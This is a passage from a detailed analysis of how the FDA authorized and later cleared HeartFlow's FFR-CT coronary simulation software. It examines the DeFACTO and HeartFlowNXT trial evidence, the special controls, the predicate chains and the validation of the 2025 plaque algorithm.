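The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not standalone machine learning or purely anatomical models such as inHEART's. It covers only part of FFR-CT, which combines machine-learned tracing with a physics calculation. For hybrids like this, Pathmanathan advised companies to separate the two parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physics, and use the FDA's other resources for the machine learning.

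Testing the artery tracing and the flow calculation separately is useful but not enough for FFR-CT. A tracing error that looks small on the scan can cause a considerably larger error in the flow calculation, so the company also has to test the two together.

The most relevant document for the part of the model learned from data is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizes its recommendations for developers: describe the model's architecture openly, validate it in representative populations, address bias early, and monitor it after launch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. For software that traces arteries, this would probably mean showing that it works on different makes of scanner and in patients with heavy calcium deposits,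 then checking for drift when hospitals buy new scanners.

The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's lower-priority "B-list", and in July 2026 the document was still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Nick Paul Taylor's MedTech Dive article *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The lack of a final version does not exempt learned software from review. The FDA has finished one narrower document on planned changes to AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

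In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The proposal rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). These two scales closely resemble model influence and decision consequence. An algorithm that only outlines arteries would probably not count as generative AI, but the FDA seems to apply much the same idea of risk to both kinds of software.

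A careful test of a learned component can still mislead if the reference measurement is wrong for the purpose. Cao and Pham (2026), in *When Measurement Conventions Masquerade as Calibration Gains in Cardiac Digital Twins*, tested four neural networks that use ultrasound to estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. On one dataset, the two more elaborate networks appeared less biased. But the hospital's reference values came from two views of the heart, while the networks used one. When the researchers applied the one-view method to experts' own outlines, the results averaged 6.3 percentage points above the hospital values, enough to explain the simplest network's apparent bias of 4.8 points. The elaborate networks' advantage disappeared on a second dataset of 1,287 scans, where the networks and the reference values used matching views.

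The study also shows that outlines can closely match those drawn by experts and still give an inaccurate measurement. On the first dataset, two networks had similar average overlap with the experts' outlines, 0.936 and 0.925. Compared with the values from the experts' outlines, the first network underestimated ejection fraction by 1.4 points and the second by 7.6. inHEART was therefore right to check the heart chambers' volumes as well as the overlap.

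### When accuracy is not enough

Vallée (2026), in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot validate a twin that doctors use to compare treatments. Medical records show what happened under the treatments that doctors chose, and doctors often give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients. In the notation of causal inference,

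E[Y | A = a] ≠ E[Y | do(A = a)]

Here Y is the outcome and A is the treatment. The left side is the average outcome among patients who happened to receive treatment a, and the right side is the average if doctors gave treatment a to everyone.

In an invented group of 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients, treatment lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Treating all 200 would therefore result in 35 deaths, compared with 50 if none were treated. But doctors treat 80 of the severe cases and only 20 of the mild ones, so 25 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated. A model without data on severity could predict both figures perfectly and still lead to the wrong conclusion that treatment raises the risk of death.

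This objection applies much less to ordinary diagnostic use. Vallée accepts that accuracy, calibration and robustness may be the main things to test in a twin used for visualization, monitoring or short-term forecasting, and estimating a patient's present FFR is closest to these uses. The estimate does involve a hypothetical treatment, because the software simulates the effect of adenosine, but doctors can check it by giving the same patient adenosine and measuring the result with a wire. The software also calculates pressure from physics, not from records of who received which treatment, so the error in the example cannot occur, although the software's assumptions about small vessels can still be wrong.

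HeartFlow's Planner is harder to test because it predicts the pressure after a doctor widens an artery. The doctor can check that prediction for the treatment the patient receives, but not in the same way for the options the doctor rejected.

In the companion paper on clinically trustworthy twins, Vallée matches the evidence to the claim. The examples in this table are not Vallée's, and some products could fit in more than one row.

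| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the patient now | FFR-CT estimates present FFR | Reliable measurements and usability tests |
| Predicts an outcome | CaRi-Heart estimates ten-year risk | Tests in other populations and periods, with predicted risks close to observed ones |
| Compares possible treatments | Planner simulates a wider artery | Explicit causal assumptions, control of confounding and sensitivity analyses |
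| Recommends or changes care | An electrical twin selects sites to burn | Prospective trials of benefit, safety monitoring and a check of how the tool fits into clinical work |

The hypothetical tool that decides alone who needs catheterization belongs in the last row, even though it outputs only a measurement. Sending everyone with a value of 0.80 or lower to the catheterization laboratory is a treatment policy, and it could do harm even if the values are accurate. V&V 40 would require more rigorous testing of such a tool, but not necessarily a different kind of evidence. A company could compare its software with the pressure wire in thousands of patients, meet the highest goal for every credibility factor, and still not know whether those patients fare better.

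## The clinical evidence behind the first FDA authorization

On November 6, 2013, HeartFlow asked the FDA to authorize version 1.4 of its FFR-CT software through the De Novo route and proposed putting it in class II. The FDA granted the request on November 26, 2014. Heartflow (2014) announced a "de novo clearance", a phrase that mixes the terms for the De Novo and 510(k) routes.

Bench tests supported the flow calculation, but only studies in patients could show whether the whole process, from scan to FFR-CT value, agreed with the pressure wire. HeartFlow had run three such studies, each with a newer version of the software than the last: DISCOVER-FLOW, DeFACTO, and HeartFlowNXT (the NXT trial mentioned earlier). *“Virtual” (Computed) Fractional Flow Reserve*, a 2015 review, reports the DISCOVER-FLOW results. The table gives the share of patients in whom each test agreed with the wire about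 whether a narrowing limited flow.

| Study | Software version | Patients | FFR-CT | Ordinary CT reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER-FLOW | 1.0 | 103 | 87% | 61% |
| DeFACTO | 1.2 | 252 | 73% | 64% |
| HeartFlowNXT | 1.4 | 254 | 81% | 53% |

The accuracy of ordinary CT reading ranged from 53% to 64%, so the studies probably differed in their patients, scans or readers. The changes in the FFR-CT column are therefore weak evidence about whether the software was improving. It is more useful to compare the two tests within each row, because both were used on the same patients.

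In its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA treated HeartFlowNXT as the validation of the software version that HeartFlow wanted to sell. It counted DeFACTO only as supporting evidence because that study had tested an older version.

### What the regulation requires

Along with the grant, the FDA created a new device type, the "coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device". It covers software that uses medical images to simulate blood flow in the coronary arteries and produces FFR or a related quantity, such as the blood supply to the heart muscle. In October 2015, the agency added the type and its special controls to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 870.1415.

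The FDA's order, *Classification of the Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software Device* (2015), lists four risks. The software might miss a diseased artery, flag a healthy one, or deliver its results late, and a doctor might misinterpret the results. The FDA concluded that the special controls could keep these risks low enough for class II.

The controls set strict requirements for measurement. The current text, eCFR's *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device*, requires the maker to compare the software's output with a clinically acceptable method across the full range of values. The maker must set and justify any cut-off before the validation study, so it cannot choose whichever one makes its results look best. The data must adequately represent the intended patients, the range of vessel sizes and the scanners hospitals use. The maker must also report how many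 scans it rejects for poor quality and give separate results for risk groups, such as patients of different ages.

The regulation also forbids the maker from treating several arteries from the same patient as statistically independent unless it can justify doing so. Two arteries in the same heart share a scan, a blood pressure reading and an estimate of muscle mass, so an error in one often comes with an error in the other. Treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

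The controls require much less evidence of usefulness. "Clinical utility" normally means that a test improves decisions or patients' health. The regulation instead requires the maker to demonstrate the "clinical utility of the device measurement accuracy" by comparing it "to that of other available diagnostic tests", and gives literature analysis as an example of how to do this. A company could therefore meet the requirement by comparing its device's sensitivity and specificity with published figures for other tests. It does not have to show that the device improved doctors' decisions or patients' health, and the regulation does not require a trial of outcomes.

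A reasonable argument for this is that FAME had already shown that patients did better when doctors used FFR to decide which narrowings to stent, so a good estimate of FFR was plausibly useful from the start. The software was also meant to supplement other information. But comparing accuracy across published studies is a weak method. The accuracy of ordinary CT reading varied by 11 percentage points even among HeartFlow's own three studies, and a literature analysis would compare studies from many different groups.

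### DeFACTO

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Fractional Flow Reserve From Anatomic CT Angiography* (Min, Leipsic and colleagues, 2012) reported the DeFACTO results. Doctors at 17 centers in five countries gave both tests to 285 patients already due for an invasive angiogram. The researchers excluded 31 patients with unreadable scans and two for whom they could not match the wire's position to the scan, which left 252.

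FFR-CT and the wire's reading are comparable only at the same point in the artery, so a separate laboratory marked the sensor's position on a three-dimensional picture of the arteries. HeartFlow then calculated FFR-CT at that point without seeing the wire's reading. This made the comparison fair, but a doctor using the product has no such mark and has to choose where to read the value.

The trial's goal was a per-patient accuracy significantly above 70%, roughly the middle of the range that earlier studies had reported for stress imaging. In stress imaging, doctors look for signs of poor blood supply while exercise or a drug makes the heart work harder. Meeting the goal required the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to be above 70%.

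DeFACTO narrowly missed this goal. FFR-CT agreed with the wire in 183 of the 252 patients, an accuracy of 73% (95% confidence interval, 67% to 78%). About six more correct results would have been enough. The FDA described the goal in its summary but did not mention that the trial missed it.

The mix of patients probably helped the software. Min and colleagues had planned for 35% of the patients to have a flow-limiting narrowing, but 129 of the 252, or 51%, had one. FFR-CT was much better at detecting disease than at ruling it out, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 54%. If those two rates had stayed the same in the planned mix, accuracy would have been

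0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.54 ≈ 0.67

The low specificity was a more serious problem than the missed target. Of the 123 patients without a flow-limiting narrowing, 56 had a positive FFR-CT result. Ordinary CT reading did worse, with a specificity of 42% and a sensitivity of 84%. Min and colleagues accepted that many false positives would remain if doctors used FFR-CT to decide who needed an angiogram.

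Doctors would be most likely to order FFR-CT for a narrowing of intermediate severity, where the scan alone leaves them unsure. In 83 patients whose worst narrowing reduced the artery's width by 30 to 70%, FFR-CT had a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 37% for ordinary CT reading. Specificity was 66% for both. In this group, the software found more disease but did not reduce false alarms. Only 27 of the 83 patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, so both sensitivity figures are imprecise.

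DeFACTO also shows how much the choice of which arteries to count can affect reported accuracy. In the 407 arteries that doctors measured with the wire, FFR-CT had a specificity of 61%. Min and colleagues then added arteries that doctors had not measured because they looked either nearly clear or almost blocked. For both tests, they assigned a value of 0.90 to the nearly clear arteries and 0.50 to the almost blocked ones, and specificity rose to 78%. The assumption has some basis, since most of these arteries were probably easy to classify, but it meant that the two tests could not disagree about them. The higher figure alone would therefore give readers too favorable an impression of the software.

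HeartFlow paid for the study. According to Min and colleagues, the company had no role in designing or conducting it, although HeartFlow's laboratory calculated the FFR-CT values.

### HeartFlowNXT

HeartFlow changed the software before the next trial. King's College London's *HeartFlow Technical Evaluation*, prepared for NICE in 2015, says the two main changes were that the new version found the edges of the arteries more accurately and modeled the resistance of the small vessels differently. When HeartFlow ran it on scans from the two earlier studies, it performed substantially better than the old versions. That was encouraging but not decisive, because the results of those studies were already known. HeartFlowNXT then tested the new version on new patients.

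Patients were also better prepared for their scans in HeartFlowNXT, where 99.6% took nitrates. In DeFACTO, false positives had been more common in patients who did not take nitrates shortly before the scan. HeartFlowNXT's results therefore reflect careful preparation as well as better software, and a hospital that often omitted nitrates might not match them.

Doctors enrolled the patients between September 2012 and August 2013, all outside the United States. As in DeFACTO, every patient was already scheduled for an invasive angiogram. The main analysis included 254 patients and the 484 arteries that doctors had measured with the wire.

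According to the FDA, the primary goal was for both sensitivity and specificity in individual arteries to be significantly above HeartFlow's minimum targets of 65% and 55%, respectively.

| Per artery | Result | One-sided 95% lower limit | HeartFlow's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.5% | 75.3% | 65% |
| Specificity | 85.8% | 81.5% | 55% |

The software met both targets easily. (The benefit and risk section of the FDA's summary mistakenly swaps the two results.) The FDA noted that it had not agreed to the targets, because the trial took place abroad, but it found the results acceptable.

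Meeting the trial's targets means little because they were so low that ordinary CT reading also exceeded both. The investigators' slides, *Diagnostic performance of non-invasive fractional flow reserve derived from coronary CT angiography* (Nørgaard, Leipsic and colleagues), report that CT reading had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 60% per artery. The software's specificity of 85.8% is impressive compared with the 60% that CT reading achieved in the same arteries, but not compared with the 55% target.

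The investigators and the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah's *NCT01757678*, give a primary goal different from the FDA's. There, the main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, calculated per patient. This is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more abnormal than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. FFR-CT scored 0.82 and ordinary CT reading scored 0.63. The available documents do not explain why the FDA and the investigators named different goals, but the trial met both.

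### Patients missing from the trial

The investigators screened 357 patients and included 254. They excluded 44 because of defects in the CT images, 27 because they did not meet the entry criteria, 22 because of poor wire measurements and 10 for other reasons.

Leaving out the 44 patients with poor scans makes the software look more widely useful than it was. FFR-CT was correct in 206 of the 254 patients who remained. If the 44 are included as patients without a result, it was correct in 206 of 298, or 69%. No result is less dangerous than a wrong one, because the doctor knows to use another test. But a hospital planning to use FFR-CT would need to allow for these patients, and the special controls sensibly require makers to report the rejection rate.

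The trial excluded people with earlier stents or bypass surgery, a heart attack in the past 30 days, a pacemaker, an artificial heart valve or a body mass index above 35. The product's label warns that its safety and effectiveness have not been evaluated in such patients, and that specificity may fall in patients with more than 1,000 Agatston units of coronary calcium, compared with an average of 302 in the trial.

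The investigators were supposed to exclude patients with suspected unstable angina, chest pain that may signal an imminent heart attack, and the FDA authorized the software only for clinically stable patients. Yet the FDA's summary lists 22% of the patients who had recent chest pain as having unstable angina. The summary does not explain the figure, but HeartFlowNXT may have used "unstable" for patients similar to those DeFACTO classified as having "worsening" angina.

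HeartFlowNXT included no Black patients and only three Hispanic patients (1.2%). The FDA was concerned that American minority patients might have more calcium in their arteries, which makes an artery's edge harder to trace, because high body mass index, high blood pressure and diabetes are more common among them. The agency therefore examined accuracy at different calcium levels and compared HeartFlowNXT with the American patients in DeFACTO, of whom 11% were Hispanic and 4% were Black. Performance held up at every calcium level below 1,000. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between patients with and without diabetes, high blood pressure or a high body mass index.

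This evidence is indirect. DeFACTO had only four Black participants, according to Min and colleagues, and HeartFlow analyzed their scans with the older software. The analysis supports the claim that moderate calcium does not ruin the calculation, but it cannot detect a difference with another cause, such as how small vessels respond to adenosine. The average body mass index in HeartFlowNXT was 25.6, barely above the usual overweight threshold, so the trial also had limited data on heavier patients, whose scans tend to be noisier.

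The regulation calls for data that are "adequately representative of the intended use population". The FDA evidently thought HeartFlow had met this standard, but it wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the results applied beyond patients with symptoms who had already had a CT scan and were due for an angiogram. The authorized use is broader, covering stable patients with symptoms and coronary artery disease whether or not they are due for an angiogram.

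The difference affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. In HeartFlowNXT, 31% of patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, and 65% of positive FFR-CT results were correct. If only 15% of a clinic's patients had such a narrowing, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 42% of positive results would be correct. Negative results would be more reliable, with 97% correct.

### Fewer false alarms, slightly more missed disease

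The FDA's summary reports results per patient only as percentages, but these counts reproduce all of them:

| Per patient | FFR-CT | Ordinary CT reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-limiting narrowing, detected | 69 | 75 |
| Flow-limiting narrowing, missed | 11 | 5 |
| No flow-limiting narrowing, false alarm | 37 | 115 |
| No flow-limiting narrowing, correctly cleared | 137 | 59 |
| Correct results | 206 of 254 (81.1%) | 134 of 254 (52.8%) |

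The gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. FFR-CT produced 78 fewer of them but missed six more patients with a flow-limiting narrowing, for a net gain of 72 correct results. In the published trial paper, *Diagnostic performance of noninvasive fractional flow reserve*, Norgaard, Leipsic and colleagues (2014) accurately describe the benefit as a marked increase in specificity.

Chance may partly explain why FFR-CT missed six more patients than ordinary CT reading. Only 80 patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, so sensitivity is uncertain for both tests. The 95% confidence interval was 77% to 92% for FFR-CT and 86% to 97% for ordinary CT reading.

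A negative result was about equally reliable with either test. FFR-CT gave 148 negative results, of which 11 were wrong (7.4%). Ordinary CT reading gave 64, of which five were wrong (7.8%). FFR-CT missed more patients because it gave more than twice as many negative results.

For each additional patient it missed, FFR-CT avoided 13 false alarms. If doctors sent every patient with a positive result for an angiogram and nobody else, FFR-CT would be the better choice unless missing one obstruction was more than 13 times as bad as doing one unnecessary angiogram. The trade looks reasonable for stable patients, because doctors can still treat their symptoms with drugs and test them again if they get worse. Catheter procedures also carry risks. In DeFACTO, the wire tore a coronary artery in two patients, who needed treatment, and a third patient had a bleed that required a transfusion and surgery.

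FFR-CT also agreed with the wire measurement more often than doctors did when they judged by eye, from an invasive angiogram, whether a narrowing took up more than half of the artery's width. These angiogram readings had a per-patient accuracy of 64%, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 51%, according to Nørgaard and colleagues. This fits the earlier finding that a narrowing's appearance is a poor guide to blood flow, even on a sharp image. FFR-CT does not replace the angiogram, however, because doctors also need the angiogram to place a stent.

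### Two tests, not two groups of doctors

The trial compared two tests, each with a fixed rule. An ordinary CT reading was positive if it showed any narrowing of more than 50%, and FFR-CT was positive at any value of 0.80 or lower. The figures of 81% for FFR-CT and 53% for ordinary CT therefore don't show how often doctors diagnosed patients correctly with and without the software.

Few doctors would follow the first rule mechanically. A doctor who sees a 55% narrowing on a scan can consider its position and the patient's symptoms, or order a stress test before deciding on an angiogram. Doctors using good judgment would probably avoid some of the 115 false alarms without any software. The trial could not measure how the software would change their decisions, because the treating doctors did not see the FFR-CT results and all the patients were already going to have an angiogram.

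HeartFlowNXT did not include stress tests, which many doctors would have considered the main alternative. In their slides, Nørgaard and colleagues plotted the trial's results beside published figures for stress echocardiography, nuclear scans and other tests. The regulation allows this kind of comparison, but the published figures came from other studies with different patients.

The FDA nonetheless listed better sensitivity and specificity per artery than "other available non-invasive methods" among the probable benefits. In its comparison with ordinary CT reading, the trial strongly supports the claim about specificity but not the one about sensitivity. Sensitivity per artery was almost the same, at 84% and 83%, and sensitivity per patient was lower for FFR-CT. Evidence that FFR-CT is more sensitive than other methods would have to come from comparisons with tests that the trial did not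 include.

The FDA reasoned that the analysis exposed patients to no new procedure, because they would already have had the CT scan. The agency acknowledged that HeartFlowNXT had not measured how often wrong results would harm patients, since no one had acted on the software's output. It judged the trial well designed and well conducted, and concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. The decision was defensible for a tool that supplements other tests, but it relied on the assumption that doctors would use a more accurate measurement sensibly.

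### What a reading of 0.78 means

FFR-CT readings of 0.78 and 0.50 both count as positive in calculations of sensitivity and specificity. A doctor can use the error table in the report to estimate how likely a particular reading is to be right. For example, if FFR-CT is 0.78 at some point in an artery, the doctor can estimate the chance that the wire would read 0.80 or lower there.

In this range, the average error was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The software read too low on average, so the best estimate of the wire's value is 0.78 + 0.03, or 0.81. The evaluation by King's College London also found that FFR-CT slightly underestimated FFR in all three of HeartFlow's studies. In DeFACTO, the average difference was 0.058.

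If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the wire would read 0.80 or lower is

P(FFR ≤ 0.80) = Φ((0.80 − 0.81) / 0.08) = Φ(−0.125) ≈ 0.45

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the average. A reading of 0.78 counts as positive, but the narrowing is slightly more likely than not to be one that doesn't limit flow by the usual criterion. Someone who read the sign the wrong way round would put the wire's value at 0.75 and the chance at 73%.

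The same method gives these estimates for other readings:

| FFR-CT reading | Expected wire value | Standard deviation | Chance that wire FFR is 0.80 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 45% |
| 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 3% |

These figures are rough because each row of HeartFlow's table covers a range of readings, HeartFlow rounded the errors to two decimal places, and real errors may not follow a normal distribution. The estimates also apply only to patients like those in HeartFlowNXT. At a clinic where disease is less common, a reading of 0.78 would probably be a false alarm more often.

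The table helps explain the trial's results. Of the patients with a positive result, 65% had a flow-limiting narrowing, but that average combines very low readings, which are usually right, with borderline ones, which are often wrong. Because the software tends to read low, its errors push more healthy arteries below the cut-off than diseased arteries above it, which is consistent with the trial's 37 false alarms and 11 missed patients. Lowering the cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more disease.

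The bias remained in a later version of the software. In a sample report for version 2.0, HeartFlow (2017) gave an average error of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.09 for readings between 0.76 and 0.80. By the same calculation, the chance that a reading of 0.78 reflects a flow-limiting narrowing falls to about 33%, although Innolitics lists almost the same overall sensitivity and specificity for versions 1.4 and 2.0.

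Running the analysis again may also change the reading. King's College London cites the repeatability study that HeartFlow submitted to the FDA, in which 95% of repeat analyses differed by −0.06 to 0.08. On that basis, an artery with a reading of 0.78 could easily come out above 0.80 the second time. Repeat pressure-wire measurements in the study varied by a similar amount. But the arteries studied had an average FFR of 0.89, so the study provides less evidence about readings close to 0.80.

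An error near the cut-off usually matters less than one far from it, because an artery with a true FFR of 0.81 carries almost the same risk as one at 0.79. A doctor can reasonably treat a reading of 0.78 as a reason to look more closely at the scan and the patient's symptoms, or to order another test. The FDA also expected doctors to use the software this way. In its summary, the agency describes FFR-CT as "one of several clinical data points" and gives the variability of the results as the reason.

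## How later versions and competing products are cleared and monitored

The FDA authorized version 1.4 of HeartFlow's software in 2014, and by 2025 the company had reached version 4.0. A company can make minor changes to a cleared device without a new 510(k), as long as it reviews and documents them. It needs a new 510(k) for a major change to the intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. HeartFlow has filed a series of 510(k)s, and in each it named an earlier version of its own software as the main predicate.

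### HeartFlow's chain of clearances

This table covers five of the clearances and the evidence described in the public records.

| Clearance | Main change | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 (K152733) | Version 2.0 of the FFR-CT software | New analysis of the HeartFlowNXT scans |
| August 2016 (K161772) | One phrase in the indications | None |
| December 2018 (K182035) | Where the product ends and connected software begins | None |
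| October 2022 (K213857) | Plaque analysis | Comparison with an older plaque program, but no new clinical trial |
| July 2025 (K250902) | Retrained plaque algorithm | Doctors' annotations on scans from 100 patients |

Some of these applications involved almost no change to the product. In August 2016, HeartFlow changed its description of the product from "post-processing" software to "coronary physiologic simulation" software, according to the application reproduced in Innolitics' *FFRct*. In the 2018 application, HeartFlow clarified the product's boundary at its programming interface, through which other programs exchange data with it. According to the record on Innolitics, HeartFlow stated that the product's functions, architecture and design had not changed. Yet the version number had risen from 2.0 to 2.18, which suggests that the company had released smaller updates without separate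 clearances.

The application cleared in 2022 was more substantial because HeartFlow wanted to add plaque analysis. It therefore named a second predicate, Autoplaque, a plaque program from another company. The FDA's database shows that the agency received the application in December 2021 and cleared it 308 days later, compared with 113 days for version 2.0.

The intended patients also changed. In 2018, the software was for "clinically stable symptomatic patients with coronary artery disease". By 2022, it was for patients with *suspected* coronary artery disease, according to Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis*. The newer wording could include many people with little or no disease, in which case a larger share of positive results would be false alarms.

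The clearances after January 2016 added little public evidence about the accuracy of FFR-CT. HeartFlow submitted no new clinical data in August 2016 or in 2018. The FDA cleared Planner in 2019 and version 3 of the main software in January 2021, but the version 3 summary contains no specific study results, according to Innolitics. Innolitics lists no new trial for 2022, and the new results in 2025 concerned plaque. HeartFlow's 2025 summary refers readers to K161772 for earlier studies. That application relied on K152733, which relied on data from patients enrolled in 2012 and 2013.

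Predicate chains are meant to let a new version of a device rely on evidence from an earlier one. Repeating a trial to change one phrase would waste money and expose patients to unnecessary catheter procedures. But the evidence behind a recent clearance may be much older than the clearance itself, and a reader has to open several documents to find out how old it is.

### Testing a new version on old patients

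For version 2.0, HeartFlow ran the new software on the stored HeartFlowNXT scans and compared its results with the original pressure-wire readings. The company described the data as "sequestered", meaning that it had kept them separate from the data its developers used. The record on Innolitics gives these results:

| | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per artery | 83.5% | 84.2% |
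| Specificity per artery | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity per patient | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Specificity per patient | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy per patient | 81.1% | 80.0% |

HeartFlow tested both versions on the same scans and wire readings, so differences between patients could not explain a change in accuracy. This makes the comparison good at detecting errors accidentally introduced by an update, such as a new tracing algorithm that misses narrowings the old one found. The results suggest that overall accuracy had barely changed.

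Meeting the formal pass mark was much weaker evidence of equivalence. HeartFlow kept the original trial's targets, which required the lower confidence limits to exceed 65% for sensitivity and 55% for specificity. A version with about 75% sensitivity and about 61% specificity would probably have passed despite being clearly worse than version 1.4. A stricter test would have limited how far the new version could fall below the old one.

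Two versions can also have similar average results but disagree about individual patients. If version 2.0 found ten narrowings that version 1.4 had missed, and missed ten that version 1.4 had found, their sensitivity would be identical. HeartFlow had the data to count these cases, but the public summary does not report how many arteries crossed the 0.80 cut-off between versions.

Some patients also seem to be missing from the second analysis. Innolitics gives the sample size as 254, but the per-patient percentages fit a group of 235, of whom 74 had a flow-limiting narrowing and 161 did not. Those counts reproduce every figure for both FFR-CT and ordinary CT reading. They also explain why the accuracy of ordinary CT reading changed from 52.8% to 51.9%, even though updating the FFR-CT software was no reason to reread the scans.

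HeartFlow did not explain the difference in its summary. Version 2.0 may have failed on 19 scans, a stricter quality check may have rejected them, or the company may have had an unrelated problem with the data. If the 19 are counted as patients without a result, version 2.0 was correct in 188 of 254 patients (74%), compared with 81% for version 1.4. Version 2.0's 80% accuracy is therefore reassuring only if the 19 patients are missing for a harmless reason.

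Reusing a test set cannot show how the software performs in people unlike those in the set. HeartFlowNXT included no Black patients and few heavy ones, so a second analysis of the same scans could not show how well the software works in those groups, or with scanners that hospitals bought later.

Repeated use creates another problem, even if developers never train the software on the test data. Suppose a company builds ten versions that are all truly 80% accurate, tests each on the same 254 patients, and submits the one with the best score. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

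√(0.8 × 0.2 / 254) ≈ 0.025

If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 84% on average. Versions of the same program make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still favor the company. Nothing in the public record suggests that HeartFlow chose version 2.0 this way, and its overall accuracy did not rise in the retest. The risk of an inflated score grows each time a company uses a score to decide what to do next.

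### The 2025 plaque algorithm

The July 2025 clearance included new test data, but for a different task, finding and measuring plaque in the artery wall. HeartFlow had retrained the algorithm that does this, added ways to display and measure plaque, and automated some of its internal quality checks. The FDA clearance documents give performance figures only for the plaque algorithm.

The company tested the old and new algorithms on scans from 100 patients with 583 lesions (areas of plaque). The scans came from ordinary commercial cases at 67 US institutions, and HeartFlow kept them in a restricted library to prevent accidental use in training. Half of the patients were women, and the mix of scanner brands closely matched that of the company's customers. In these respects, the test set represented American practice better than HeartFlowNXT, which had no American patients. The summary does not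 report race or ethnicity.

Expert doctors supplied the reference standard by marking where plaque was and outlining it. The main analysis left out places where the marks and outlines did not overlap, because HeartFlow wanted to test the algorithms only where it had a reference for both the location and the volume of the plaque. But the doctors may have found plaque hard to judge in those places. If so, leaving them out made the test easier for both algorithms.

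HeartFlow reported three main results:

- Sensitivity for locating plaque, calculated point by point, was 0.151 (15.1 percentage points) higher with the new algorithm.
- The Dice score was 0.8 for both algorithms, and the new one had to score above 0.7.
- The average error in plaque volume differed by 8.1 cubic millimeters per region, in favor of the new algorithm.

The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap:

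Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area in the first + area in the second)

Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0. The score falls when the software misses plaque or marks healthy tissue as plaque.

It may seem odd that sensitivity rose so much while the Dice score stayed the same. One explanation is that the new algorithm marks more tissue as plaque, including more tissue that is not plaque. This invented example has 1,000 points that doctors marked as plaque:

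| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque points found | 720 | 871 |
| Other points wrongly marked | 80 | 307 |
| Total points marked | 800 | 1,178 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 87% |
| Share of marked points that are plaque | 90% | 74% |
| Dice score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The example is also consistent with the new algorithm's better volume measurement. The old algorithm marks 200 too few points and the new one marks 178 too many, so the new algorithm's total is slightly more accurate, even though more of its marks are in the wrong place.

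The actual trade-off may have been smaller, because HeartFlow rounded the Dice scores to one decimal place. If the unrounded scores were 0.76 and 0.84, the share of correct marks need not have fallen at all. The company listed this share, called precision, among its test measures but did not publish the result, which would have shown whether it fell.

According to AuntMinnie's *HeartFlow secures 510(k) for next-gen algorithm*, the company reported a 21% improvement in plaque detection over its first algorithm. This could be the same result as the 0.151 gain in sensitivity. If sensitivity rose 15.1 percentage points, from 72% to 87.1%, that would be a relative increase of about 21%. But HeartFlow did not publish the starting sensitivity in its summary, so this match is only a guess. Readers could also take "21% improvement" to mean that doctors now diagnose 21% more patients correctly, which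 the study did not test.

HeartFlow divided the 583 lesions into 60,555 small areas and reported very strong statistical significance. But the test had only 100 patients, and areas in the same lesion are not independent, just as arteries from the same patient are not. The summary does not explain how the statistics accounted for this.

The study compared the software with doctors' markings on old scans. It did not measure patient outcomes, and nobody received different treatment because of the new algorithm. When HeartFlow announced the clearance in September, it also announced that the insurer Cigna would cover plaque analysis from October, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Heartflow's Next-Generation Plaque Analysis Platform Cleared by FDA* (2025). Insurance coverage may bring the analysis to many more patients, but it is not evidence that the analysis helps them.

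### Changes that the FDA authorizes in advance

The 2025 clearance included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the 2022 clearance did not have. Under the plan, HeartFlow can make three kinds of changes to the plaque algorithm without another 510(k):

1. Adjust the settings that control training when the company adds new training data.
2. Give the algorithm three-dimensional information about the surroundings of each part of the artery.
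3. Fine-tune the processing of the algorithm's output in certain complex regions, which the plan's protocol defines.

Every updated algorithm must pass the same tests. Its sensitivity for plaque and its volume error must be non-inferior to the original model's, meaning no worse by more than a fixed margin. Its Dice score must stay above 0.7. HeartFlow must introduce the changes step by step and describe each one in the "What's New" section of the user instructions.

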